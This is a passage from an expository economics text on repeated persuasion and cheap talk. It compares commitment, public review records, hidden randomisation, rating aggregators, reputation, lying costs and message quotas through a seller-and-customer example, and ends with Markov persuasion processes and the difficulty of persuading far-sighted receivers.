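The same reasoning applies to any number of states and messages, as long as the sender cares only about the receiver's action. Let S(ω) be the set of messages the sender sends with positive probability in state ω, and let S be the set of all its messages. As before, v(μₛ) is the sender's stage payoff when message s leaves the receiver at posterior μₛ. In each row of the table, the sender maximises over all Bayes-plausible policies, and the sum in the middle row runs over the states.

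| Source of credibility | Sender's best average payoff | In the seller's case |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | max Σ τ(μₛ) v(μₛ) | 2/3 |
| Repetition with a full public record | max Σ μ₀(ω) min{v(μₛ) : s in S(ω)} | 1/3 |
| None (one-shot cheap talk) | max min{v(μₛ) : s in S} | 0 |

A committed sender gets the average payoff of its messages. A sender that relies on a full record instead gets the *lowest* payoff among the messages it uses in each state, averaged over the states. When it uses several messages in one state, it has no temptation to overuse the least rewarding one, so that message needs no punishment. Every other message must lead to enough later disbelief to cancel its extra payoff, or the sender would never send the least rewarding one. The sender therefore ends up with the lowest payoff for that state whichever message it sends.

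The minimum applies state by state because the record eventually reveals the state, so customers can punish recommendations of bad items without punishing recommendations of good ones. One-shot cheap talk has no later punishment, so nothing stops the sender from using its most rewarding message in every state, and it can count on only the lowest payoff among all its messages.

The seller's best committed policy shows the difference. A good item always leads to a sale. A bad item leads to a sale half of the time, so its average payoff is 1/2 and its minimum is 0. The three formulas therefore give

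- 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 with commitment,
- 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3 with a full record, and
- 0 with one-shot cheap talk.

No other policy improves on the last two values. The customer's beliefs average to 1/3 whatever the seller does, so at least one of the messages the seller uses for bad items must leave her belief below 1/2.

For some senders, all three values are positive. For example, the think tank that gets 2 from the second reform and 1 from the first earns 1 with one-shot cheap talk and 5/3 with commitment. With a full record and enough patience, it can name the good reform every time and earn 3/2. It cannot earn more, because when the first reform is the good one, at least one of the messages it sends must earn it 1 or less.

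Best and Quigley prove that the middle formula is an upper limit for every discount factor, and that a sufficiently patient sender can reach it.

### When the record is as good as commitment

An average equals a minimum only if all the values are the same. Best and Quigley therefore conclude that, with perfect monitoring, a patient sender can earn its commitment payoff if and only if the best policy it could commit to assigns one message to each state. Such a policy, which they call *partitional*, can be vague because several states may share a message, but it never involves chance. They set aside the rare cases in which a sender mixes messages that happen to have equal payoffs. Receivers can check each message against the state, so a sender that keeps to a partitional policy is never punished.

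For example, suppose each customer buys an amount equal to the square of her belief μ that the item is good. The seller's payoff, μ², is convex, so its best committed policy is full disclosure, which yields 1/3. Silence and one-shot cheap talk both yield 1/9. A patient seller can gain the whole difference through its record, without commitment.

When the receiver chooses from a short list of actions, such as buying or not buying, the condition almost never holds for a sender who cares only about which action the receiver takes. If two messages of a deterministic policy led to different payoffs, the sender could gain by occasionally sending the better one instead of the worse one, as in Kamenica and Lin's argument about the value of commitment. A full record thus matches commitment mainly when small changes in receivers' beliefs lead to small changes in their actions.

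### Why patience does not close the gap

Best and Quigley's limit is a special case of an older result from *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990), which analyses games between a long-lived player and a succession of short-lived opponents. In one example, the long-lived player chooses between two actions, U and D. It wants its opponent to respond with L, which she will do only if she expects D with a probability between 1/2 and 100/101. When she plays L, the long-lived player gets 4 from U and 2 from D. Ideally, it would play each action half of the time and average 3.

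If later opponents can inspect the device that made the random choice, a patient player can earn 3. But if they see only the action, they can't tell whether the player chose U because of a fair coin or out of greed. Each U must then be followed by a punishment that removes its advantage over D, so the player can never average more than 2. In general, the long-lived player can earn at most the payoff of the worst action in its mix.

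The seller's best committed policy is also an equal mix of two rules. Half of the time it follows the honest rule, which is worth 1/3, and half of the time it recommends everything, which is worth 1, so the worse of the two gives 1/3. Customers can see from the record which bad items the seller recommended, but not how it decided. If they could also see, after each sale, the coin flip that chose between the two rules, they could punish only the lies that the flip did not permit, and the seller could earn 2/3.

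This problem arises because the customers are short-lived, so promises about the future don't influence them. They buy only if today's odds are good enough, and the seller has to randomise to produce those odds.

A more patient seller loses just as much per lie, even though any one spell of disbelief is a smaller part of its future, because the spell must always reduce the seller's payoff by as much as the lie raised it. Fudenberg and colleagues find that the loss disappears only if the long-lived player does not discount future payoffs at all and cares solely about its average payoff over an infinite future. Any finite run of punishments then has no effect on that average, and opponents can hold the player to a target by keeping a running tally of its payoffs and punishing it when it gets too far ahead. At any discount factor below 1, even 0.999, the lower limit applies in full.

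### Reviews that are sometimes wrong

Real reviews contain mistakes. Suppose each one is correct with probability p > 1/2. If the seller recommends a bad item, the customer posts a negative review with probability p. To make the expected cost of the lie equal to 1, a negative review must now cost the seller 1/p.

Honest recommendations also become costly. A good item gets a bad review with probability 1 − p, so each recommendation of a good item carries an expected punishment of (1 − p)/p. The seller nets

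1 − (1 − p)/p = (2p − 1)/p

from a good item and nothing from a bad one. One item in three is good, so its average payoff is

(2p − 1)/(3p).

The loss comes from periods when customers disbelieve the seller even though it did nothing to deserve it. For an honest and very patient seller, each period must reduce its payoff by 1/p. Each customer who ignores the seller reduces its payoff by (2p − 1)/(3p), so a period lasts for about 3/(2p − 1) customers.

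| Chance that a review is right | Customers in each spell of disbelief | Share of customers who trust the seller | Average payoff (seller and customers alike) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no spells occur | 100% | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | about 4 | 89% | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 67% | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 33% | 0.11 |

A few mistaken reviews do little damage, but the damage grows quickly as reviews become less reliable, because the spells in which customers ignore the seller become longer and more frequent. At p = 0.6, customers spend two thirds of the time ignoring a seller that has never lied to a trusting customer. If reviews were pure noise (p = 1/2), the seller would earn zero, as in one-shot cheap talk.

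Everyone in this equilibrium knows that the punishments are undeserved. Customers correctly expect the seller to be honest while they trust it, so they know that a bad review is a reviewer's mistake. Trust must still break down, because a seller that expected forgiveness would recommend its bad items.

This gives both sides a reason to abandon the punishment. During a spell, the seller and its current customer would each gain 1/3 on average from an immediate return to honest advice, and the seller can propose it. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated cheap talk in which players never face a punishment that both would rather replace with cooperation. It proves that every equilibrium meeting this requirement gives the receiver less than the best outcome it could otherwise obtain. The threat of disbelief may therefore be less credible than Best and Quigley's calculation assumes.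 This applies even with perfect reviews, under which an honest seller is never punished but must still believe the threat.

### Why customers cannot average out the errors

Customers might try to avoid the false alarms by judging the seller on many reviews at once. If reviews are 90% accurate, an honest seller should get about 10 bad reviews per 100 sales. Customers could stop listening only if the seller got more than 15.

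This test doesn't work when the full record is public. Suppose the seller has made 99 sales and received eight bad reviews. One more bad review can't make it fail, so it will recommend the next item whatever the item's quality. The next customer can see this from the record, so she knows the recommendation means nothing and doesn't buy. The start of the batch has a similar problem. The seller prefers early sales to late ones, so it would like to use up its permitted lies at once, and the first customers would know this. Best and Quigley show that a customer who sees the whole record will follow a recommendation only if the seller would lose at least 1/p from a bad review at that moment. Any test that tolerates errors creates moments when the seller would lose less.

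They derive this from the work of Drew Fudenberg and David Levine on games in which opponents see only an imperfect signal of what a player did. Fudenberg and Levine (1994), in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, prove that when some players are short-lived, a long-lived player's highest payoff is generally greater if others can observe its actions. By contrast, if all players are long-lived and very patient, noisy signals do not reduce what they can achieve, as long as the signals satisfy a statistical condition set out in Fudenberg and Levine (1989), *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*.

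Their method also shows why the seller cannot avoid this loss. It computes the highest payoff a long-lived player can have when no continuation of the game is worth more to it than that payoff. Customers can't reward a seller already at its highest possible payoff with a better future, so they can only encourage accuracy by threatening a worse one. Because reviews are noisy, they must sometimes punish a seller that was accurate. Coarse ratings, which hide most of the record from customers, can get around this limit.

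### What a full record does for customers

A full record removes the profit from manipulation but does not guarantee honesty. With perfect reviews, the seller earns the same from honesty as from trust cycles, so it has no incentive to choose honesty, which is better for customers. Permanent babbling, which gives both sides zero, is also an equilibrium.

The punishments that deter the seller from lying also hurt customers. Those who arrive during a punishment get no usable advice and miss the good items they would otherwise have bought. When reviews are right 60% of the time, even an honest seller's customers get an average payoff of only 0.11, a third of what the seller's advice would be worth if they could always trust it.

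## Other sources of credibility: coarse ratings, reputation, lying costs and message quotas

When a full public record is the seller's only source of credibility, the seller earns at most 1/3 per period, half of what it would earn with commitment, because it must lose as much from each lie as it gains. The seller can escape this limit if the record also shows its random choices, if customers see less of the record, or if they are unsure what kind of seller they face. Another method only counts messages and needs no reviews, but it requires a more patient receiver.

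### A coin under a cup

Best and Quigley's simplest remedy adds the seller's randomness to the record. Each period then has four steps.

1. The seller shakes a coin in a cup, turns the cup over on the table and peeks at the coin. The customer watches but can't see the coin.
2. The seller learns the item's quality and either recommends the item or warns against it.
3. The customer decides whether to buy.
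4. She lifts the cup and reports the coin along with her review.

The seller warns the customer only if the item is bad and the coin shows tails. Until the customer lifts the cup, this rule looks to her exactly like the best committed policy. Afterwards, anyone can check whether the seller followed it. If the seller recommended a bad item on tails, it broke the rule, and later customers expect babbling. They go on trusting the seller if the coin showed heads, because the rule allowed that lie. When reviews are accurate, the seller never breaks the rule and earns 2/3 per period. A discount factor above 3/5 is enough to deter a forbidden lie, which gains the seller 1 today but loses it 2/3 in every later period.

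The coin must stay hidden until the customer has decided. If she saw heads first, she would know that the seller recommends everything that day, and she wouldn't buy.

The method works for any number of states if a random number between 0 and 1 replaces the coin. Best and Quigley prove that a patient enough sender can then get any payoff that commitment could give it, as long as that payoff exceeds its worst stage payoff. Nobody has to enforce a contract or verify the policy in advance, but the sender needs a device that it can't rig or open early. Best and Quigley suggest a time-lock safe or a blockchain.

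The coin also reduces the damage from mistaken reviews, since a bad review on heads carries no penalty. If each review is correct with probability p, the seller averages

2/3 − (1 − p)/(6p).

This is 0.65 when reviews are right 90% of the time and 0.56 when they are right 60% of the time. Under an ordinary full record, the corresponding figures are 0.30 and 0.11. Customers would have shared those smaller amounts equally with an honest seller, but now they get nothing on average.

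### Ratings that hide the record

A *review aggregator* is a third party, such as a shopping site, that collects all the reviews but shows customers only a good or bad rating. In Best and Quigley's model, a good rating lasts for a long block of sales, after which the aggregator counts the negative reviews. If there are few enough, the seller keeps its good rating for another block. Otherwise, the rating turns bad for a fixed number of periods, during which customers ignore the seller. The seller knows when the next count will happen, but customers don't.

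Luck has little effect on the test when blocks are long. Suppose that reviews are 90% accurate and that the seller recommends 45% of its bad items, slightly less than in its best committed policy. About 47% of the items it sells are then bad, and about 48% of its reviews are negative. In a block of 10,000 sales, it gets roughly 4,790 negative reviews on average, and chance rarely adds more than 150. If the aggregator fails sellers with 4,950 or more negative reviews, this seller fails less than once in a thousand blocks, so it is almost never punished unfairly. It earns about 0.63 per period. To pass reliably, it has to keep bad items below half of its sales, so on average a recommendation leaves customers more than half sure that the item is good.

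Customers who see the full record can't run such a test themselves, because the test creates moments when the seller has nothing to lose by lying. These moments still occur with an aggregator, and a seller that prefers early sales may recommend everything at the start of a block and become careful later. But a customer who sees only "good" can't tell whether she has arrived near the start or the end, so she judges the recommendation by its average accuracy over the block and follows it. In the formal model, the aggregator shuffles the order in which customers arrive, so they can't work out their position from the date either.

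This method requires the aggregator, instead of the seller, to commit. The aggregator must stick to its test and keep the reviews hidden until the block ends. Best and Quigley argue that this is a weaker assumption than seller commitment, because the aggregator doesn't know the quality of the items in advance and could publish the complete reviews after each block for customers to check its work.

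In their 2017 draft, Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender can come as close as it likes to its commitment payoff in this way. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024, they prove more broadly that a record of coarse summary statistics can support any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk, including the best committed policy, without costly punishment. But no rating can make short-lived receivers take an action that is bad for them at every belief.

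### Counting recommendations

A simpler scheme would give the seller a quota, letting it recommend two thirds of its items without any check on their quality. According to Best and Quigley, this fails because a seller that prefers early sales would use up the whole quota on the first customers. Its recommendations would then carry no information about quality, and customers would ignore them.

A budget can work for a sender who advises many receivers at once, because then no receiver comes first. Best and Quigley use this idea to interpret a 2002 rule change, when the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body began requiring firms to disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. They cite two studies of what followed, by Barber and colleagues (2006) and Kadan and colleagues (2009). "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% of the total to 51% almost immediately, and to 42% by the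 following year. Prices also began to react more strongly to a "Buy", which suggests that clients found it more convincing.

In Best and Quigley's explanation, clients used to see only the broker's advice to them, and the disclosure let everyone see how often the broker said "Buy". Suppose a third of investments are good and the broker doesn't care which client buys. The broker can then recommend all the good investments and distribute its remaining "Buy" messages at random. Clients will follow this advice as long as no more than two thirds of the messages are "Buy", and the broker stays within that limit because clients would otherwise stop believing it.

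The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Best and Quigley acknowledge that the model also has equilibria in which disclosure changes nothing, and that real brokers care which investments they sell. They suggest that brokers might do better under a rule closer to the aggregator in the model, with a coarser rating, a secret review period and a test that takes account of how the investments turned out. Even if the brokers became more convincing, the model's prediction for clients is ambiguous.

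### A reputation for lying at a fixed rate

Customers may also trust a seller because they think it might be unable to change its policy. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) assume the seller is one of two types. A strategic seller does whatever pays best. A *behavioural* seller always follows the same policy, recommending every good item and a fixed share of the bad ones. Customers see the full record but not the type, and the seller's *reputation* is the probability they assign to it being behavioural.

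If the behavioural seller recommends 49% of its bad items, customers who recognised it would follow its advice. A strategic seller can copy it. If it does, customers who expect noticeably different behaviour will see evidence in the record that they were wrong, so they can make that mistake only a limited number of times. A very patient seller hardly cares about those few periods. So in every equilibrium it earns close to 0.66 or more, with any nonzero initial reputation, however small. Mathevet and colleagues derive this from a general theorem that Fudenberg and Levine proved in 1992.

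The result does not contradict the argument that random lying gains the seller nothing, because that argument holds when only later disbelief can make the seller indifferent between lying and warning. If the seller has a reputation, a warning also improves it, while a lie damages it. In Mathevet and colleagues' computations, the seller's best available payoff always rose with its reputation. This gain can make up for the sale lost by warning, so no customer has to ignore useful advice.

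When its reputation is very high, the strategic seller recommends everything, and customers still buy because they think it is probably behavioural. At intermediate levels, it lies at random, and changes in its reputation are enough to keep it indifferent between lying and telling the truth. At low levels, these changes are not enough, and some lies must still lead to wasteful disbelief. As the seller becomes more patient, the intermediate range grows to cover nearly all reputations. The seller's lying rate there approaches 1/2, as in the best committed policy, even if the behavioural type lies much less. Mathevet and colleagues prove this assuming that sellers with better reputations lie more, which held for very patient sellers in all but one of the cases they computed.

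Because the strategic seller lies more often than the type it imitates, its reputation tends to decline, and once it has none left it can earn no more than 1/3. The cost of this decline depends on the type. Suppose that the behavioural seller recommends a quarter of its bad items, and customers expect a strategic one to recommend half. A warning about a bad item is then 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as likely to come from the behavioural type, and a lie is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as likely. If the seller wants to keep its reputation steady, the share q of bad items that it recommends must satisfy

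1.5^(1−q) × 0.5^q = 1,

which gives q = log 1.5/log 3, or about 0.37. The seller's payoff is then 1/3 + (2/3)(0.37), or about 0.58. Since a seller in the intermediate range is indifferent between lying and warning, holding its reputation steady earns it the same as its equilibrium behaviour, so 0.58 is roughly what a very patient seller can get. If the behavioural type lies almost half of the time, the figure approaches 2/3, because customers need a very long time to tell the two types apart.

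For a less patient seller, imitating such a type can be a mistake. When the two types behave almost identically, a warning improves the seller's reputation too little to make up for the lost sale. In computations with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, a strategic seller did better for most levels of reputation by imitating a type that lied 20% of the time than one that lied 30%, even though the 30% type was closer to the ideal.

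Similar manipulation is possible even when the sender can't invent its messages. *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2026) studies an agent, such as a company reporting to a credit rating agency, that knows whether it is good or bad. Each period it privately gets two readings and must disclose exactly one. Suppose a reading is favourable 60% of the time for a good agent and 40% of the time for a bad one. By choosing which reading to disclose, a good agent can make between 36% and 84% of its reports favourable, and a bad agent between 16% and 64%. Because these ranges overlap, both types can produce the same share of favourable reports, and their reports then reveal nothing. If the figures were 80% and 20%, the ranges would not overlap, and the decision-maker would eventually learn whether the agent is good or bad.

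When the ranges do overlap, the agent can let the decision-maker's belief rise to her acceptance threshold and then keep it there by reporting at the uninformative rate. Bird and Frug show that the long-run acceptance rate can get arbitrarily close to the rate under commitment, unless her initial belief is just below the threshold.

### Private costs of lying

Mathevet and colleagues' result requires customers to believe that some sellers lie at a fixed rate regardless of profit. Pei instead assumes that sellers are reluctant to lie. A seller gains 1 from a sale and suffers a psychological cost c whenever its recommendation doesn't match the item's quality. The cost never changes, and only the seller knows it. For now, suppose that c is below 1 for every seller, so that any seller would lie about a bad item if customers believed its recommendation.

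Lying costs lower what commitment is worth. The best committed policy sells every good item and an equal number of bad ones, and the seller pays c for each lie. With prior μ₀, its commitment payoff is therefore

μ₀ + μ₀(1 − c),

or (2 − c)/3 in the seller's case. If customers know c, repetition with a full public record can't raise the seller's payoff above μ₀, or 1/3.

Pei proves that secrecy about c changes this. Let c₁ be the highest cost that customers think possible. As the seller's discount factor approaches 1, the highest equilibrium payoff of a seller with cost c approaches

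μ₀[1 + (c₁ − c)/(2μ₀ + c₁(1 − 2μ₀))].

For a prior of 1/3, this simplifies to 1/3 + (c₁ − c)/(2 + c₁). A seller with no lying cost can earn 0.53 if c₁ is 0.5 and 0.64 if c₁ is 0.9. As c₁ approaches 1, every type's payoff approaches its commitment payoff.

Customers have more reason to trust a seller with a high lying cost, since it gains less by deceiving them. A seller with a lower cost benefits if customers mistake it for one with a higher cost. The seller with cost c₁ has nobody more trustworthy to imitate, so it can't earn more than 1/3. The probabilities of the types don't appear in the formula because they affect only how long a reputation takes to build, which matters little to a very patient seller.

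The formula comes from two limits. First, while customers trust the seller, it can't on average recommend more than half of its bad items. Second, no type can behave in a way that would give the highest-cost type more than 1/3 if that type copied it. For example, when c₁ is 0.5, the best case for a seller with no lying cost is that customers trust it 80% of the time and ignore it the other 20%. It recommends half of its bad items while they trust it and everything while they ignore it, so it earns 0.8 × 2/3, or 0.53. A seller with a lying cost of 0.5 that did the same would lose 0.13 from lying to customers who trust it and 0.07 from lying to those who ignore it. That would leave it with exactly 1/3, so it has no reason to switch.

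In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, customers begin by trusting the seller. Both types of seller randomize between lying and honesty, but the type with the high lying cost lies a little less. Customers think a high cost more likely after each warning about a bad item and less likely after each lie. This phase ends when they become certain that the cost is high or when the seller has lied too often. From then on, customers either receive honest advice or ignore the seller, so the seller no longer lies successfully. The more patient the seller is, the longer the first phase lasts.

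Some sellers may have a cost above 1 and prefer honesty even when customers would believe a lie. Pei calls these types ethical. If the seller can declare at the start whether it is ethical, their presence does no harm to the others. If it can only recommend items, the lower-cost types can reach their commitment payoffs exactly when

c₁(c* − 1) ≤ 2,

where c* is the lowest cost among the ethical types. A single ethical type with a cost of 1.8 satisfies this condition, since 1.8 × 0.8 is 1.44. Adding another with a cost of 3 breaks it, since 3 × 0.8 is 2.4. The first ethical type can now build a reputation as the second and prosper by being honest, so it is less willing to tell the occasional lies that gave dishonest sellers cover. The possible presence of a very honest seller can thus lower the profits of dishonest ones.

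Pei regards the main result as a proof of concept, because it covers only games of this form. Receivers' uncertainty about the sender can also hurt the sender. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), the sender publicly commits to an experiment but can then secretly run more and disclose the results it likes. The sender can't obtain its commitment payoff in any equilibrium if receivers are sufficiently uncertain how many more experiments it can run and selective disclosure would help it after its best experiment.

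### Message quotas

In the methods so far, either receivers or a third party learn something about past states, or a direct limit restricts how often a sender can recommend. In Jain's model, the receiver never observes the state and counts the sender's recommendations itself. This check is weaker than a calibration test, which compares a sender's stated probabilities with what happened, but it is enough for some senders.

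Suppose a single long-lived customer deals with the seller in blocks of 300 periods. In each block, she allows it 200 "buy" messages and 100 warnings. Once the seller has used up either quota, she treats every remaining message in the block as the other kind. The seller therefore makes 200 sales per block whatever it says. Since it doesn't care which items it sells, it is willing to recommend all the good ones and half of the bad ones. An average block then contains 100 sales of good items and 100 of bad ones, which leaves the customer just willing to buy and gives the seller its commitment payoff of 2/3.

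The quota fixes how often the seller uses each message, but the seller still chooses which items get which message. If bad items were cheaper to make, it would fill its quota with the 200 bad items in an average block, and the customer would stop listening. Jain says that Lin and Liu's *Credible Persuasion* (2024) studies a one-period model and assumes that the sender can't change its message frequencies. Jain shows how repetition can create this restriction. A patient sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state can then reach its commitment payoff, even if the state persists, as the quality of the seller's batches does.

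Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022) came to the opposite conclusion about a similar game with independent states. As Jain describes their work, they find that repetition without feedback can't close the gap between cheap talk and commitment, and that it gives no benefit to a sender who cares only about the receiver's action, so the seller would earn nothing.

These results differ because they use different definitions of equilibrium. Kuvalekar and colleagues require a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each player does what is best for itself after every possible history. Jain uses *uniform equilibrium*, in which a player may forgo a small gain. For any positive margin, there must be one pair of strategies from which no sufficiently patient player can gain more than that margin by deviating.

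The difference becomes important towards the end of a block. If the seller has already used its 100 warnings and sends another, the customer is supposed to buy an item that she knows is bad. This happens about three times on average in a block of 300 periods, so she loses about 0.01 per period. Uniform equilibrium allows this because longer blocks make the average loss as small as we like, but perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules it out because she would do better to refuse each time. The seller also forgoes a small gain, since it could make its sales earlier by sending all its "buy" messages first.

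Jain's receiver is patient, but it nearly always acts as a short-lived receiver would. The sender can't see the receiver's actions, so the receiver has no reason to sacrifice anything today to influence later messages. The quota depends on the few exceptions. A customer who lives for only one period would refuse to buy a bad item, because she would bear the full loss of 1. Without such customers' cooperation the quota has no effect, so Jain's result doesn't carry over directly to short-lived receivers. A platform could enforce the quota for them, but the seller's preference for early sales would then ruin the scheme, as it ruins Best and Quigley's budget.

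### When a less detailed record helps receivers

When receivers are short-lived, then, giving them less information about the sender's past can make the sender more persuasive. If reviews are perfectly accurate, a full record allows an honest equilibrium in which the seller and its customers each get 1/3. Replacing the full record with a lenient rating can raise the seller's payoff to nearly 2/3 and reduce the customers' payoff to almost nothing. No rating can give customers more than the 1/3 they get from honest advice, so they can't gain from the change if they already have an honest seller and accurate reviews.

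When reviews contain mistakes, customers may gain too, because the rating avoids the long spells in which they ignore an honest seller. Suppose that the rating lets a share s of the items sold be bad. Customers then gain

(1/3)[2 − 1/(1 − s)]

on average. With a full record and an honest seller, they gain (1/3)[2 − 1/p], where p is again the chance that a review is right. They therefore prefer the rating if s is less than 1 − p, which means that the share of bad items among those sold must be smaller than the share of reviews that are wrong. With reviews that are right 60% of the time, customers benefit even if the rating lets 30% of sales be bad. With reviews that are right 90% of the time, the same rating harms them.

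The platform chooses how strict to be. Best and Quigley consider one that takes a fixed share of the sellers' profits. It wants those profits to be high, but it also needs customers, and more of them come if they expect to gain. For example, suppose that the number of traders on each side grows in proportion to their average gain and to the square root of the number on the other side. The platform then does best with a rating that gives sellers 0.52 and customers 0.15, and lets about 36% of sales be bad. Customers do better under this rating than with a full record and an honest seller only if reviews are right less than 64% of the time. If the number of customers depended more strongly on their gain, the platform would choose a stricter rating.

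Best and Quigley also discuss ratings for news sources on social media. Readers ignore an unknown source because they have no usable record of it. A rating can help both the source and its readers by giving the source some credibility to lose. A well-known newspaper already has a public record that gives it a reason to be accurate. Its readers are the most likely to lose from a rating, because it may let the newspaper mislead them more often without losing their trust.

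## When one receiver's action shapes what the next one faces

So far, a customer's purchase has affected only her and the seller. Later customers might read her review, but her purchase did not change what the seller could offer them. Many other actions do change the situation that later receivers face. A driver who follows a navigation app onto a side road slows the cars behind her, and the first diner in a new restaurant produces the only evidence about its food. A patient sender then cares about the results of the whole sequence of actions, while each short-lived receiver cares only about the result of her own.

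### A purchase that costs later customers

To illustrate, we can add an assumption to the seller example. Each purchase also lowers later customers' combined payoff by 0.6, say because every delivery adds to traffic on their streets. They bear this loss whether or not they buy, so it doesn't affect their decisions.

A short-lived customer still buys whenever her posterior is at least 1/2, so the seller's best committed policy is unchanged, and two in three customers buy. Buyers still gain nothing on average from the items. But each customer now passes on an expected loss of 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4, so the customers as a group lose 0.4 per arrival. If the seller had said nothing, nobody would have bought or lost anything.

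A customer's own message can't hurt her on average, even if earlier purchases have lowered her payoff by K. She loses K whatever she does, with or without the message, so the guarantee from the one-period case still holds. But that guarantee takes other customers' actions as given, and the seller's policy changes their actions too. All of her loss comes from the messages the seller sent to them.

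A single customer who stayed for the whole sequence would count the later cost as her own. Buying at posterior μ would be worth 2μ − 1 − 0.6 to her, so she would buy only if μ were at least 0.8. The seller could then recommend all the good items but only an eighth of the bad ones. She would buy with probability 5/12 and break even on average. Short-lived customers would do even better as a group under full disclosure. They would buy only the good items, and each purchase would bring the buyer 1 and cost the others 0.6, for an average gain of 0.13.

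| Receivers and policy | Chance of a sale | Buyers' own gain | Cost to later customers | Net gain to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived, silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short-lived, seller's best policy | 0.67 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| One receiver who counts the later cost, seller's best policy | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Short-lived, full disclosure | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The last column excludes the seller's payoff, which equals the chance of a sale. With that payoff included, the seller's best policy still creates a total of 0.27 for everyone, compared with 0.47 under full disclosure.

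If each purchase imposes a later cost of c, the seller's best policy gives short-lived customers an average payoff of −2c/3, so any positive cost leaves them worse off than if the seller had said nothing. Full disclosure gives them (1 − c)/3 on average. If c is above 1, even full disclosure leaves them worse off as a group, because each customer gains from buying a good item but her purchase costs the others more than she gains.

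### Markov persuasion processes

In *Sequential Information Design*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed the general model of this situation, the *Markov persuasion process*, with online platforms in mind. One of their examples is a ride-hailing company that knows where passengers are waiting but can't order its freelance drivers to go there.

The model separates two kinds of fact. The *situation* s, such as how many drivers are already in each district, is public, and receivers' actions change it. The *state* ω, such as which passengers want a ride right now, is drawn afresh each period, and only the sender sees it. (Wu and colleagues call the situation the "state" and the hidden fact the "outcome".) Each period has five steps.

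1. A new receiver arrives with a prior μ over the hidden state and a payoff function u.
2. The sender publicly commits to a signal structure π for each possible situation.
3. The sender sees the situation s and the state ω and recommends an action.
4. The receiver acts, collects her payoff and leaves. The sender collects its own payoff v.
5. Chance picks the next situation s′, with probabilities that depend on the current situation, the state and the receiver's action.

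It is enough to consider messages that recommend actions. If a richer message would have led the receiver to choose a, she will also choose a when the sender just recommends it. But she must be willing to follow the recommendation, which gives the *obedience constraint*. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

Σ μ(ω) π(a|s,ω) [u(s,ω,a) − u(s,ω,a′)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the hidden states. In the seller's case, a recommendation to buy covers every good item and a share x of the bad ones, so the constraint is 1/3 − 2x/3 ≥ 0. This gives the familiar limit of x = 1/2.

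The sender's best total payoff from period h onwards, starting in situation s, is

V_h(s) = max E[v(s,ω,a) + V_{h+1}(s′)],

where the maximum is over all signal structures that satisfy the constraint. The next situation, s′, affects what the sender maximises, but it doesn't appear in the obedience constraint at all. As long as each step is good enough for the receiver who takes it, the sender can lead the sequence anywhere. A later cost of 0.6 or 6 would make no difference to what it can persuade short-lived customers to do.

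### Why myopic receivers are easier to plan against

This also makes the sender's planning problem easier. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in an infinite-horizon version of the model, a sender can compute its best policy against a myopic receiver in *polynomial time*, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

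Their argument relies on each obedience constraint involving only one situation. The sender can therefore work out, for each situation, which patterns of states and actions obedient recommendations could produce. It can then plan as if it were choosing the actions itself, limited to these patterns. There are infinitely many patterns, but linear inequalities describe them, so the sender can find the best plan by linear programming.

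A far-sighted receiver breaks this separation, because whether she obeys in one situation depends on the information she expects in the next. The sender therefore has to design the policy for all situations together. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best policy is then NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the sender a share 1/λ^(1−ε) of the best payoff for any positive ε, where λ is the number of situations in which the hidden state is uncertain. This is true even if the hidden state has only two possible values. The proof shows that a good approximation would also solve the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two of them connected, which is already known to be hard.

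A small example from the same paper shows how the far-sighted receiver acts differently. In the first situation, either of two actions takes the receiver to a second. One action gives her a payoff of 1 and the other a payoff of -1, and only the sender knows which is which. From the second situation, she can return to the first or move on to a third, where the sender wants her to be. A payoff counts half as much if it comes one period later.

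With a myopic receiver, the sender reveals the better action. The receiver takes it and moves on to the third situation, which gives the sender a payoff of 6. A far-sighted receiver who expects the same help every time keeps returning to the start to get it again, and the sender gets only 4/3. One remedy is for the sender to deliberately name the better action only 10% of the time and name an action at random otherwise. The receiver still enters, but the help is no longer valuable enough to make her return.

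The sender can also threaten to withhold all future information if she disobeys. In this example, the threat makes her follow the same path as the myopic receiver. Gan and colleagues prove a more general result using an *advice-myopic* receiver, who cares about her future payoffs but assumes that the advice will stop after the current period. The best policy against her is easy to compute, and by adding the threat, the sender can earn the same payoff from a fully far-sighted receiver.

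The hardness result covers only policies with limited memory. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) shows that a sender who uses the whole history can do better and also avoid the computational problem, at least when the number of periods is finite. The sender's policy summarises the history as a promise about the receiver's future payoff, which the sender must keep. If the receiver will obey even when disobeying would gain her a tiny amount, an algorithm can find a policy of this kind in polynomial time that gives the sender at least as much as the best policy that gives her no reason to disobey.

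So a far-sighted receiver is protected because the sender has to give her more later if she passed up a good opportunity earlier, not because the sender's planning problem is too hard. The sender never owes a short-lived receiver anything beyond the current period.

Gan and colleagues also tested their algorithms on randomly generated problems with ten situations, ten actions and ten hidden states. When the two sides' payoffs were unrelated or positively related, the sender's best policy earned almost as much as directly controlling the receiver would have. Results were very similar for myopic receivers and for far-sighted receivers under threat, but this comparison is not very informative because, with random payoffs, every action leads to an equally good future on average, so looking ahead hardly changes what a receiver does.

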